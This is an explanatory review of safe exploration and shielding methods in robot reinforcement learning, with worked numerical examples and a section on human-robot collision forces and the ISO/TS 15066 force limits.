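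The comparison is good evidence that a rover in such terrain needs both conditions. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment used a constant β of 2. The theorem's formula for β includes the term 300 · *I* · log³(*t*/δ), where *I* measures how much the robot can learn from *t* measurements. With *I* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this already makes the interval about 90 standard deviations wide on each side at the first measurement, and a rover that cautious would hardly move. With β = 2 the interval is 1.4 standard deviations on each side, so a move that only just passes has, according to the model, about an 8 percent chance of being steeper than the threshold. (The threshold was 25 degrees, which left some margin.)

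Turchetta and colleagues explain that they, like Moldovan and Abbeel, aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, so the risks accumulate. After ten independent moves at δ = 0.98, the rover may have only about an 82 percent chance of being able to undo them all.

### When the robot doesn't know where its actions lead

SafeMDP assumes that the robot knows the result of every action and that the only unknown is which terrain is safe. This is reasonable for a slow rover on a grid. But a drone in a gusty yard can't predict exactly where its thrust will take it, so it can't be sure of a way back even with a perfect map.

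In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues assume neither known dynamics nor a safety function. They call a state safe if the robot can get from it to a state already known to be safe. Their algorithm needs to know only how fast the result of an action can change as the starting state or the action changes. For example, suppose the result can shift by at most 1.2 m for each metre the starting state shifts, and the robot has already tried an action from a state half a metre away. The same action must now take it to within 0.6 m of the earlier result. Each past trial gives a circle like this that must contain the new result, so the result lies where all the circles overlap. If every state in the overlap is already known to be safe, the action is safe.

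Given the constants, this guarantee is certain rather than probable, but it requires a world without randomness. It covers only the robot's ability to return, so a bump counts as safe if the robot can back away afterwards.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use a Gaussian process to predict the robot's motion. Under model predictive control, a robot plans some steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. Koller and colleagues require every plan to end in a known safe set, so that at each new step the robot still has at least one safe course of action. However, this doesn't ensure that the robot learns enough to do its task well.

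*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds that assurance without requiring resets. The robot keeps a set of all the dynamics that fit its data so far. A plan must obey the constraints and end in the safe set under all of these dynamics. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a situation the robot is still uncertain about.

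Suppose a drone doesn't know how strongly the draught in a doorway will push it. Its plan must clear the door frame for every plausible draught and end in a stable hover. A robot with unknown dynamics can't be sure of arriving at any particular spot, but the drone will learn something wherever it ends up. It can take its planned measurement if it arrives, and otherwise it can work out the draught's strength from how far it was pushed off course.

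The drone needs a plan that would take it back to the hover, but it doesn't have to carry out that plan after each measurement. Whenever it learns something useful, it replaces the plan with a new one. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm, SageDynX, never violates the constraints and within a limited time finds a policy close to the best one it could safely have learned. In simulations of both a racing car and a drone flying a heart-shaped course, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth of that of two simpler methods, one that didn't learn and one that explored before pursuing the task. Each plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds to compute.

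The theorem covers only policies that the robot can reach by gradually extending what is known to be safe. The robot will never find a better route that lies beyond a stretch it can't check without risk. A strict return rule would even keep a rover on its landing platform if it couldn't climb back up, unless its designers also count the ground below as a safe start.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also from ETH Zurich, relies on a safe policy instead of a safe set. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost the cautious policy would still incur after that action. If the sum would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 3, the learner can continue if the forecast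 is 1.5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 2.5.

Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. But the guarantee limits the expected cost of an episode, so it permits some collisions if the cost limit does. Each episode also starts from a fresh state, and they list learning from one continuous run without resets among the problems still to solve. Prajapat and colleagues obtained their result without resets, but in simulation.

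### Learning the way back by trial

All these methods start from a model whose errors they can bound, which may not be available for a robot with many joints or a camera. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains one policy to do the task and a second, the reset policy, to return the robot to its starting state. The two take turns, so the robot resets itself between attempts at the task.

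The reset policy has a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well a reset would go after action *a* in state *s*. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed, much like the return probability in δ-safety. Before the robot takes an action from the task policy, it checks *Q*. If *Q* is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. A single network's estimate can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train 20 networks and, in most experiments, switch to the reset policy if any network's estimate is below the threshold.

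When the reset policy fails *N* times in a row, the algorithm labels the state irreversible and asks a person to reset the robot. This rule of thumb can be wrong, because the reset policy may not have learned enough yet. A larger *N* reduces unnecessary manual resets, but a robot that really is stuck wastes more time.

All their tests were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent, and the robot needed no more steps to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushes a puck reached the same reward as under ordinary training with half the manual resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and did better at the end, since it spent less time lying at the bottom. For the arm, raising *N* from 1 to 4 cut the resets by a further factor of 2.5 but cost up to a quarter of the reward. (These figures are medians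 over the training runs that solved the task, though in most experiments all five did.)

A way back is useful even when every mistake can be undone. In one task, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup. A robot that learned only the task kept the ball in the cup after the first catch because that earned the most reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below the cup. The robot with a reset policy took the ball out and practised catching it.

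However, learning a way back doesn't protect the robot the first time it makes a given kind of mistake. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method therefore assumes that the robot survives its early failures and that someone is there to reset it. It also counts all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

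*When to Ask for Help* aims to reduce the work of supervising a robot. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot could still get back from a state. When the prediction falls below 0.5, the robot calls for help without first failing at several resets. A person then puts the robot back and answers questions about where it went wrong.

PAINT needs few queries about which states are reversible, because once the robot is stuck it stays stuck. States are reversible until the robot gets stuck and irreversible afterward, so the algorithm can find the change by binary search. It queries the middle state of the run, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 25,000 steps takes about 15 queries.

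In about 3 million simulated steps, a robot moving a mug on a table called for help 80 times, and one inserting a peg called 124 times. That was up to 15 times less often than with earlier methods, including *Leave no Trace*, but a person still had to answer about 1,000 questions for the mug task and 2,000 for the peg task. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back made about 750 calls and needed answers to nearly 9,000 questions.

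The classifier learns which places are reversible only as well as the task requires. In a maze with trenches, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the robot could easily have returned. These mistakes did no harm in the maze, and even helped by keeping the robot on the path, but they would make the classifier a poor guide for a robot with a new destination.

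*When to Ask for Help* also proves a limit on how much reward a policy can lose if the classifier is wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200 units of discounted reward for a classifier that is off by at most 0.01 in every state. No policy can get more than 100, so the limit is informative only for errors below about 0.005. The theorem concerns the policy's reward, so it doesn't limit how often the robot gets stuck while it learns.

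Both works leave real robots to future research. A real robot would also have to work out from its sensors whether a reset has succeeded. After a robot using PAINT calls for help, it may keep moving randomly for a while to collect more examples of irreversible states. This is harmless in simulation, but a real arm moving this way could hurt someone walking over to it.

### A safe start, smooth ground and a world that stays the same

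The methods with proofs need a safe place to start. For SafeMDP, this can be a single state in which the robot can stay put, which is easy to provide for a rover on level ground. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a novice helicopter pilot, who at first flies so low that the helicopter would land safely if it were switched off. A small aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its safe start would have to be something like a holding circuit.

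Prajapat and colleagues require more, namely that the robot can stay in the safe set forever and get from any state in it to any other within a fixed time. This is ergodicity again, but only inside a region the designer has picked, where an engineer has some chance of checking it. Their result about reward also requires the robot to know its dynamics well within that region. A designer who has to learn those dynamics by experiment needs another way to keep the robot safe in the meantime.

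Smoothness is the more doubtful premise in buildings. A floor is level up to the top stair, so every measurement a robot takes on the landing supports the prediction that the next half metre is level too. Turchetta and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee safety in unvisited places if the safety function can jump. Even for Martian terrain, they had to tune the distance over which heights were similar in their model to get both safety and useful exploration. A camera with a view of the stairs would help because the robot could measure the edge before reaching it.

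Contact causes a similar problem for methods that learn the dynamics. A drone's motion changes gradually as it approaches a wall and abruptly on contact, so data from free flight give no bound on what happens at the wall. These methods can still be sound if they avoid contact altogether, but then they can't teach a robot to push, grasp or lean on things.

Smooth dynamics can also make small errors grow. In the analysis by Prajapat and colleagues, an error of *e* per step can grow to *e* · (1 + *L* + *L*² + …) over a plan, with one term per step, where *L* now limits how fast two nearby paths can separate. With *L* = 1, an error of 1 mm per step can add up to 5 cm after 50 steps. With *L* = 1.1, the same error can reach 1.16 m. To be safe for every possible path, a plan would then need more than a metre of clearance on each side, and the robot might find no acceptable plan in a narrow corridor.

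The third premise is that the world doesn't change after the robot explores it. SafeMDP never removes a state it has accepted, and Prajapat and colleagues likewise assume that the safe set never shrinks and that the true dynamics stay fixed. If someone leaves a pallet across the entrance to an aisle while a warehouse robot is exploring it, the robot's map still shows a way back that is now blocked, although every measurement was correct when the robot took it. The map also becomes wrong as the battery runs down, unless the designer includes charge in the state, so that the robot counts as able to return from a distant shelf at 80 percent charge but not at 20.

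A designer could let old measurements expire, but then the accepted set can shrink while the robot is in the part being removed. The proof would no longer guarantee a safe path from there to the rest of the set. A learned reset policy can adapt to the pallet if it keeps training, but only after the robot has got stuck behind the pallet.

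## How does a backup controller stop a robot before failure becomes unavoidable?

Just before each action, a shield checks whether the backup controller could still prevent a failure afterwards, given the current positions of the robot and the obstacles. It therefore doesn't need a map of the places the robot can recover from, which would become wrong when someone left a pallet in an aisle. The guarantee assumes only that the robot can still avoid the failure. The proof doesn't depend on whether the robot would survive a failure or could make up for the loss.

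### Checking one action at a time

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced a version of this idea that several later methods extend. The learner can be any policy, including a neural network that nobody has examined. The designer supplies a backup controller and an invariant safe set, within which the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For a car, the backup controller could brake fully, and the set could be all states in which the car is stationary and touching nothing.

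At every step, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the learner's proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for up to *N* steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant safe set without a violation on the way, the real robot carries out the learner's action.
4. If the simulated robot has a violation, or hasn't reached the set when the *N* steps are over, the real robot carries out the backup controller's action instead.

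The car in the earlier example is travelling at 6 m/s, 5 m from a wall. Braking at 4 m/s², it would stop half a metre short of it. Suppose the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the learner proposes holding the speed. That would take the car 0.6 m closer, and simulated braking from there ends in a collision, so the car brakes now.

After one step of braking, the car is at 5.6 m/s with 4.42 m left and needs 3.92 m to stop. The margin is still half a metre, because full braking shortens the stopping distance by as much as the car travels. After three steps, the speed is 4.8 m/s, and another step at constant speed would use only 0.48 m of that margin. The learner's action therefore passes with 2 cm to spare, and the learner regains control after 0.3 seconds, long before the car would have stopped. Bastani describes the same alternation for a robot that runs as fast as it can. The backup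 controller slows the robot down, and the learner takes over again as soon as that is safe.

Verifying a controller in advance for every state the robot might meet can take effort that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The shield instead examines only the current state, and the work per decision grows in proportion to *N*. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the check as failed, which at worst slows the robot down.

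### Why a check at every step is enough

In the proof, a state is recoverable only if this one backup controller brings the robot from that state into the invariant safe set within *N* steps without a violation. The proof shows by induction that a robot in a recoverable state will still be in one at the next step.

If the current state is recoverable, the next state will be too, whichever controller acts. The learner's action passes the check only if it leads to a recoverable state. If it fails, the backup controller acts instead. Because the current state is recoverable, the backup controller's path leads safely into the invariant set. After one step, the rest of that path still leads there, so the next state is also recoverable. If the robot is already in the set, the backup controller keeps it there.

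The robot starts in the invariant safe set, so by induction it never enters an irrecoverable state, and no recoverable state is a safety violation. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes the argument by stating that the backup policy, when started in a recoverable state, keeps the robot in recoverable states.

The proof assumes nothing about the learner and little about the backup controller. Bastani builds this controller from a recovery policy, which drives the robot towards a resting state, and an equilibrium policy, which holds it there. The recovery policy can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. If it performs poorly, more simulations fail and the learner acts less often, but the robot is no less safe. Only the equilibrium policy and its invariant set need their own proof.

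For a robot that would tip over at rest, such as a pole balanced on a cart, Bastani uses a linear controller and a function *V* that never increases under that controller near the upright position. All states with *V* below some level then form an invariant set, and an optimisation program finds the highest level for which he can prove this. The proof requires polynomial dynamics, so he used a polynomial approximation for the cart-pole, and he acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't formally hold there.

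In his simulations, the cart had to move to the right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) of vertical. He trained the learner on 200-step runs, where it was safe even without a shield. On 1,000-step runs without the shield, almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every state it visited was safe over 100 random runs. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

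A shield may still let a rover roll into a crater it can't leave, because the rover can stand safely on the crater floor. The designer can prevent this by limiting the invariant safe set to resting places from which the rover can return home.

### When the robot doesn't know exactly how it will move

Bastani assumes that the shield can predict the robot's motion exactly. Suppose instead that the road may be wet, and braking may slow the car by anywhere from 3 to 4 m/s every second. At the lower rate, the car needs 6 m to stop from 6 m/s, so a 5 m gap no longer passes the check. The shield would allow the car this close to the wall only at about 5.5 m/s or slower, even when the road turns out to be dry.

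*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) was an early extension of model predictive shielding to random motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) argues that such extensions either assume known dynamics or rely on heuristics that break the guarantee. Its method starts without a model of the dynamics and learns one using a Gaussian process for each state variable. The designer still has to supply a linear backup controller and a set of states that stays invariant under every disturbance up to a known size.

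Goodall and Belardinelli, who devised the method, replace "recoverable" with "ε-recoverable". Suppose the learner acts once and the backup controller then acts for *N* steps. The starting state is ε-recoverable if

P(no violation occurs, and the robot reaches the invariant safe set within *N* steps) ≥ 1 − ε.

To check this, the method represents the current state as a narrow distribution, since the sensors are noisy, and uses the learned model to predict how that distribution changes at each step. The exact distribution would have a complicated shape, so the method approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This gives an ellipsoid of plausible states at each step, which is large where the robot has little data. The learner may act if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

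If the model estimates the car's braking at 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25, the shield has to allow for braking as weak as 3.05 m/s², because the ellipsoids in the experiments extend 3.82 standard deviations from the mean. The car would then need 5.9 m to stop, so the 5 m gap is too short. If more experience with the brakes reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the weakest plausible braking is 3.81 m/s². The car then needs 4.7 m, so the same gap is long enough.

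One theorem limits the risk over a whole run. If the designer tolerates a risk ε<sub>*t*</sub> at step *t*, the chance of any violation is at most the sum of these tolerances. This requires that the robot starts in the invariant set and that the set really is invariant under the backup controller. With a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> per step, a run of 200 steps is free of violations with probability at least 98 percent. (The paper gives 10<sup>−5</sup> in places, but the bounds it lists fit 10<sup>−4</sup>.)

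A further theorem shows that the ellipsoid check proves a state ε-recoverable if the dynamics are smooth, the Gaussian processes are well calibrated (the true motion stays within their stated error), and the predicted distributions are close enough to normal. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last condition using 5,000 samples per step. On the easiest obstacle-avoidance task, the distribution failed the test at 13 of the 21 steps they list. They consider the condition broadly met, and a test with that many samples does detect slight departures from normality. The stated tolerance is also right only for a single flat boundary and is too optimistic for the ellipsoid as a whole. An interval of 3.82 standard deviations holds about 99.99 percent of a normal distribution in one dimension, but an ellipsoid of that radius in the cart-pole's four dimensions holds about 99.4 percent.

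They compared the method on ten simulated tasks with Bastani's shield, which had the exact dynamics and a noise-free environment, and with methods that limit violations only on average, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Both shields reached a safety probability of 100 percent on every task by the end of training.

| Task | Reward, Gaussian-process shield | Reward, Bastani's shield | Reward, CPO (safety) |
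|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole that has to move | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) |

Violations did occur early in training, when the Gaussian processes were not yet calibrated. The theorem doesn't cover that period, so these results support its use for a robot that already has a good model, but give less support for its use on one that is just starting to learn.

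The hopping robot got its 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learner never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli report this and conclude that finding large enough invariant sets for such machines is an open problem. They also did not prove that the small set was invariant. They checked each candidate set with 256 simulated runs, and 256 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent.

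Speed is another obstacle. On the cart-pole, choosing an action with the new check took 1.7 seconds with *N* = 20 and 6.5 seconds with *N* = 100. Simulating 5,000 random futures instead took 36 and 116 seconds, and a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> would require about 46,000 futures. If these are times for a single decision, as the description suggests, the new check is much faster than sampling but still too slow for a car that decides ten times a second.

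### Learned estimates instead of a proof

A robot that sees the world through a camera may have neither a usable model nor a known invariant set. *Recovery RL*, from 2020, is an early method for such robots. In place of the simulation it uses a neural network, the risk critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a violation after action *a* in state *s*. If *c* is 1 in a violating state and 0 otherwise, the critic learns from the relation

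*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · γ<sub>risk</sub> · E[*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The recovery policy takes over from the task policy when this estimate exceeds a threshold, and its training teaches it to pick actions that the critic rates as low in risk.

The discount lowers the estimated risk of distant collisions. With γ<sub>risk</sub> = 0.9, a collision that is certain but 15 steps away has a value of 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 0.21, and would fall below a risk threshold of 0.3. At ten steps a second, 15 steps take 1.5 seconds, which is exactly the time our car needs to stop from 6 m/s.

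If the recovery policy keeps replacing the task policy's actions, the task policy may never learn that they were bad. *Recovery RL* therefore records each result as if the robot had carried out the action the task policy proposed. The task policy then learns that proposing a dangerous action leads wherever the recovery policy takes the robot.

The critic needs examples of violations to learn to recognise them, so the designers train it beforehand on recorded ones. These may come from supervised demonstrations or from the robot's earlier mishaps. The method aims to avoid failures during learning, but it therefore requires similar failures to have happened before, under conditions in which they were survivable.

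*Recovery RL* achieved a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated settings, and three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. This shows that separating the two policies helps, but the ratio alone doesn't give the number of violations. The mechanism protects the robot only if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk.

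Thomas and colleagues do without a backup controller and rely on their penalty of *C* for every step after a violation. How large *C* must be depends on *H*, the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. A robot that stays safe earns at least *r*<sub>min</sub> per step for ever. A robot that takes an unsafe action earns at most *r*<sub>max</sub> for *H* steps and then −*C* for ever. The safe course is worth more whenever

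*C* > (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>)/γ<sup>*H*</sup> − *r*<sub>max</sub>.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a car that needs 15 steps to stop requires a penalty of 0.16. For the drone over the sea with twenty minutes of flight left, *H* is 12,000 at ten steps a second, and the penalty would have to exceed 10<sup>52</sup>. The method therefore depends on the assumption that failure follows soon.

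The result extends to imperfect models. If the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, the learner can value each action by its worst case. As long as at least one action is worth *r*<sub>min</sub>/(1 − γ) or more in the worst case, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this by averaging over several learned models, because the worst case proved too cautious and hindered exploration, and by looking 10 steps ahead without knowing *H*. On four simulated robots it had far fewer violations than several methods that learn without a model, including a version of *Recovery RL*, at a comparable reward. The robots still fell during training, as expected when a learner has to fit its model to experience.

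### How the guarantee fails

The induction must start from a recoverable state. If someone switches on the shield when the car is 3.8 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, no action can pass the check, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The same happens in the middle of a run if a child steps out 3.8 m ahead, even though every earlier check was correct for a road without a child. To keep the guarantee, the simulation would have to include people who might be hidden behind parked cars, and the robot car would have to pass those parked cars slowly. Bastani leaves robots that can't see everything to future work. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can handle moving obstacles if it has a model of how the obstacles move, and they list learning that model as an open challenge. Even the invariant set is doubtful around people, since someone can walk into a car that has stopped.

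Too short a horizon makes some checks overly cautious and others unsafe. Bastani's shield requires its simulation to end in the invariant safe set. If it simulates only one second of braking, it refuses any action that leaves the car faster than 4 m/s, even on an empty road, because the simulated car is still rolling when the second ends. This keeps the car safe but slow. A check that only looks for violations within the next second can allow a crash. At 12 m/s and 13 m from a wall, the car passes this check because it can hold its speed for one second without hitting the wall, but it needs 18 m to stop.

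Small random risks accumulate over many steps. At a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> per step, the bound on the total risk reaches 100 percent after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten decisions a second. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the designer can let the tolerance shrink over time so that the sum stays finite, for example with ε<sub>*t*</sub> = ε/((*t* + 1)²π²). For a total risk of 2 percent, the tolerance after an hour is then about 1.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. The ellipsoids would have to extend about seven standard deviations, where the method depends entirely on the far tails of the distribution being normal, and 5,000 samples are too few to check that. A single push stronger than the assumed maximum also voids the proof, because the set was invariant only under pushes up to that maximum.

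### What happened on real robots

A shield switches from the learner to the backup controller all at once. Many engineers instead use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive in recoverable states and negative outside them. A filter changes the learner's action only as much as needed to keep *h* from falling faster than *k* · *h* per second, so the robot must approach the boundary of the recoverable states more and more slowly.

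In our example, *h* can be the spare distance, which is the gap minus the stopping distance. For a car with speed *v* and acceleration *a*, the rule becomes *v*(1 + *a*/4) ≤ *k* · *h*. With *k* = 2.6 and half a metre to spare at 6 m/s, the car has to brake at 3.1 m/s² or more. With no spare distance, it has to brake at the full 4 m/s². If *h* is −2 cm, the rule requires 4.03 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so no action satisfies it. Designers therefore add a slack variable that lets the filter break the rule with a penalty, so that it always returns some action.

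This situation came up in the experiments in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026). Derajić trained neural networks to estimate *h* from a robot's sensor readings and tested one on a delivery robot that drives at constant speed and avoids obstacles only by steering. The robot got through all ten obstacle layouts with this filter, while the best planner without one got through seven. Occasionally *h* dropped slightly below zero, possibly because of sensor noise or differences between the model and the robot. No collision followed, because the obstacles in the model were a little larger than the real ones and the filter quickly made *h* positive again. Derajić states that no guarantee applies while *h* is negative.

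Two other papers describe the same thing with pedestrians. In *CN-CBF* (2026), whose method is also part of Derajić's dissertation, the value became slightly negative while a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian, and an added buffer zone prevented contact. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports ten trials in which one or two people deliberately walked into the robot's path, and the robot avoided them every time. In the trial whose measurements are shown, *h* stayed close to zero and dipped below it as the people passed. The network had learned from an idealised robot, whereas the real one had slipping tyres and delayed perception.

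The margin worked in these ten trials, but ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 percent. The margin protects people only while it is larger than the combined error of the model, the sensors and the brakes. In Derajić's drone simulations, with obstacles like those used in training, the learned filter succeeded in 91.5 percent of 200 runs, and the rest ended in collisions or ran out of time.

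## When is a collision survivable, and for whom?

When a robot's safety margin is too small and the robot hits a person, the harm depends first on the robot's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 10 kg delivery robot moving at 0.5 m/s carries 1.25 J, about as much as a 1 kg bag of flour that has fallen 13 cm. At 2 m/s it carries 20 J, about as much as the same bag after a 2 m fall. The person may absorb only a small part of that energy, and the harm also depends on how stiff the contact is and how small an area it covers.

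### From energy to force

Safety engineers usually model an impact as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, *m*<sub>R</sub>, is the robot. The other, *m*<sub>H</sub>, is the part of the body it hits, and the spring has the stiffness *k* of the tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the consequences step by step. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. The total momentum doesn't change, so this common speed is *m*<sub>R</sub> · *v*/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is stored in the spring, and it equals

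½ · μ · *v*², where μ = *m*<sub>R</sub> · *m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).

A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*), so the peak force is

*F* = *v* · √(μ · *k*).

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, use a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for an adult's hand. If the 10 kg robot hits a free hand at 2 m/s, the hand absorbs only 1.1 J of the robot's 20 J of kinetic energy, because the hand is light enough to be knocked aside. The peak force is 412 N. A hand trapped against a wall can't recoil, which corresponds to an infinite *m*<sub>H</sub>, so it absorbs all 20 J and the peak force is 1,732 N. Even at 0.5 m/s, the robot exerts 433 N on a trapped hand, slightly more than it exerts on a free hand at 2 m/s.

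Robots that drive along the floor mostly hit legs, which absorb nearly as much of the collision energy as a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues note that safety engineers assign a thigh an effective mass of 75 kg, although it weighs about 9.8 kg, because a standing person can't pull a leg back from an impact. On that assumption, the leg absorbs 17.6 of the robot's 20 J.

Padding lowers the peak force because that force grows with the square root of the stiffness. A bumper with a stiffness of 10 N/mm in front of the hand reduces the combined stiffness to 8.8 N/mm, since the softer of two springs in series compresses more. At 2 m/s, the force on a free hand falls from 412 to 141 N, and the bumper compresses by 14 mm. The force on a trapped hand falls to 594 N, but only if the bumper can compress by 59 mm. A thinner bumper would bottom out and stop cushioning the hand for the rest of the impact.

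An impact exerts more pressure when the contact area is smaller. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exerts more than 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 N/cm² and causes little or none. A rounded robot can therefore become dangerous when someone fits it with a narrow gripper or gives it a screwdriver to carry.

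These formulas describe only the first moments of contact. If the robot keeps pushing, the force on a trapped person depends on the robot's motors, and a strong machine can crush someone even when it moves too slowly to have much kinetic energy.

### Force limits for people

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. It describes four modes of collaboration, and the limits apply to power and force limiting, the only mode that allows physical contact.

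The limits for sustained contact rest largely on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification sets limits at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

Dividing a force limit by √(μ · *k*) gives a speed limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 130 N, a stiffness of 150 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg for the skull and forehead. The 10 kg robot would reach that force limit at 0.19 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, it would hit the forehead with about 338 N.

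The specification's derivation of its speed limits assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't spring apart. Critics have objected that few real impacts are fully inelastic. Zanella and colleagues reply that the limits are the same without this assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and whether the bodies rebound afterwards doesn't change that peak.

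Deciding which limit applies is a more practical difficulty. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification defines its two types of contact inconsistently. It first defines contact as transient if the body part can recoil and quasi-static if it can't. Later, it adds that transient contact must be short and quasi-static contact must last. Many collaborative robots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand caught between such a robot and a table is trapped for only a moment. This contact is quasi-static under the first definition, but the later one suggests that it is transient. Guidance from the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA counts a contact as transient if it lasts up to half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards.

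The permitted speed of a robot near a person's hand can vary by a factor of eight, depending on whether the hand is free to move and whether contact is transient or sustained. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses a limit of 280 N for transient contact. Under that limit, a 10 kg robot may travel at 1.36 m/s if the 0.6 kg hand is free to move, but only 0.32 m/s if the hand is treated as immovable. For sustained contact, the force limit is halved, which lowers the speed limit for an immovable hand to 0.16 m/s.

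Backing away shortens the contact, which matters if the robot would otherwise keep pressing, but it can't reduce the first peak in force. In the spring model, the force on the trapped hand peaks about 18 milliseconds after contact, before a robot that makes ten decisions a second will have reacted. It therefore seems right to treat a hand that might be trapped as immovable, however quickly the robot retreats. Zanella and colleagues recommend this, along with the stricter force limits for sustained contact.

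The robot's mass is uncertain too. The specification estimates an arm's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, but the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. If that mass is higher than the estimate, the calculated speed limit is too high. Kirschner and colleagues assessed four commercial arms and found reliable figures for joint masses from only one manufacturer.

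In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for integrating industrial robots into workplaces, and included the limits unchanged in an annex. The new edition also stops describing robots themselves as collaborative and uses the term only for applications, meaning a robot with a particular tool and task in a particular place. Zanella and colleagues consider the older usage hazardous because people may conclude that a light, rounded arm needs no further precautions.

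The annex doesn't resolve the doubts about the pain data. The Mainz study included no children and measured slowly applied pressure, so the limits for impacts rely on a multiplier. ISO/TS 15066 states that its data are limited and may need revision. Zanella and colleagues point to newer experiments with controlled impacts, some of which distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain people will tolerate.

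A good argument for using pain anyway is that it begins below the level of mild injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury at the point of contact. Injury thresholds, the alternative, come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about minor injuries in living people. But a person can also be hurt after the contact. Someone unsteady on their feet might fall after a push well below the pain limit and break a hip. The spring model ends at the moment of greatest compression, so it doesn't include the fall.

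### A guarantee that the robot will have stopped

A robot that keeps to these limits still has to be allowed to touch people. Forbidding contact altogether would mean keeping the robot out of every inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama, who introduced that concept, defined it over everything the robot and the obstacles do from then on, which a robot can't check in a street. *SafeGuardPF* (Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2016) gives the two usual reasons: sensors have a limited range, and nobody knows how other people will move. If the robot has to allow for people who can outrun it and may do anything, a collision might be unavoidable from any state near a person.

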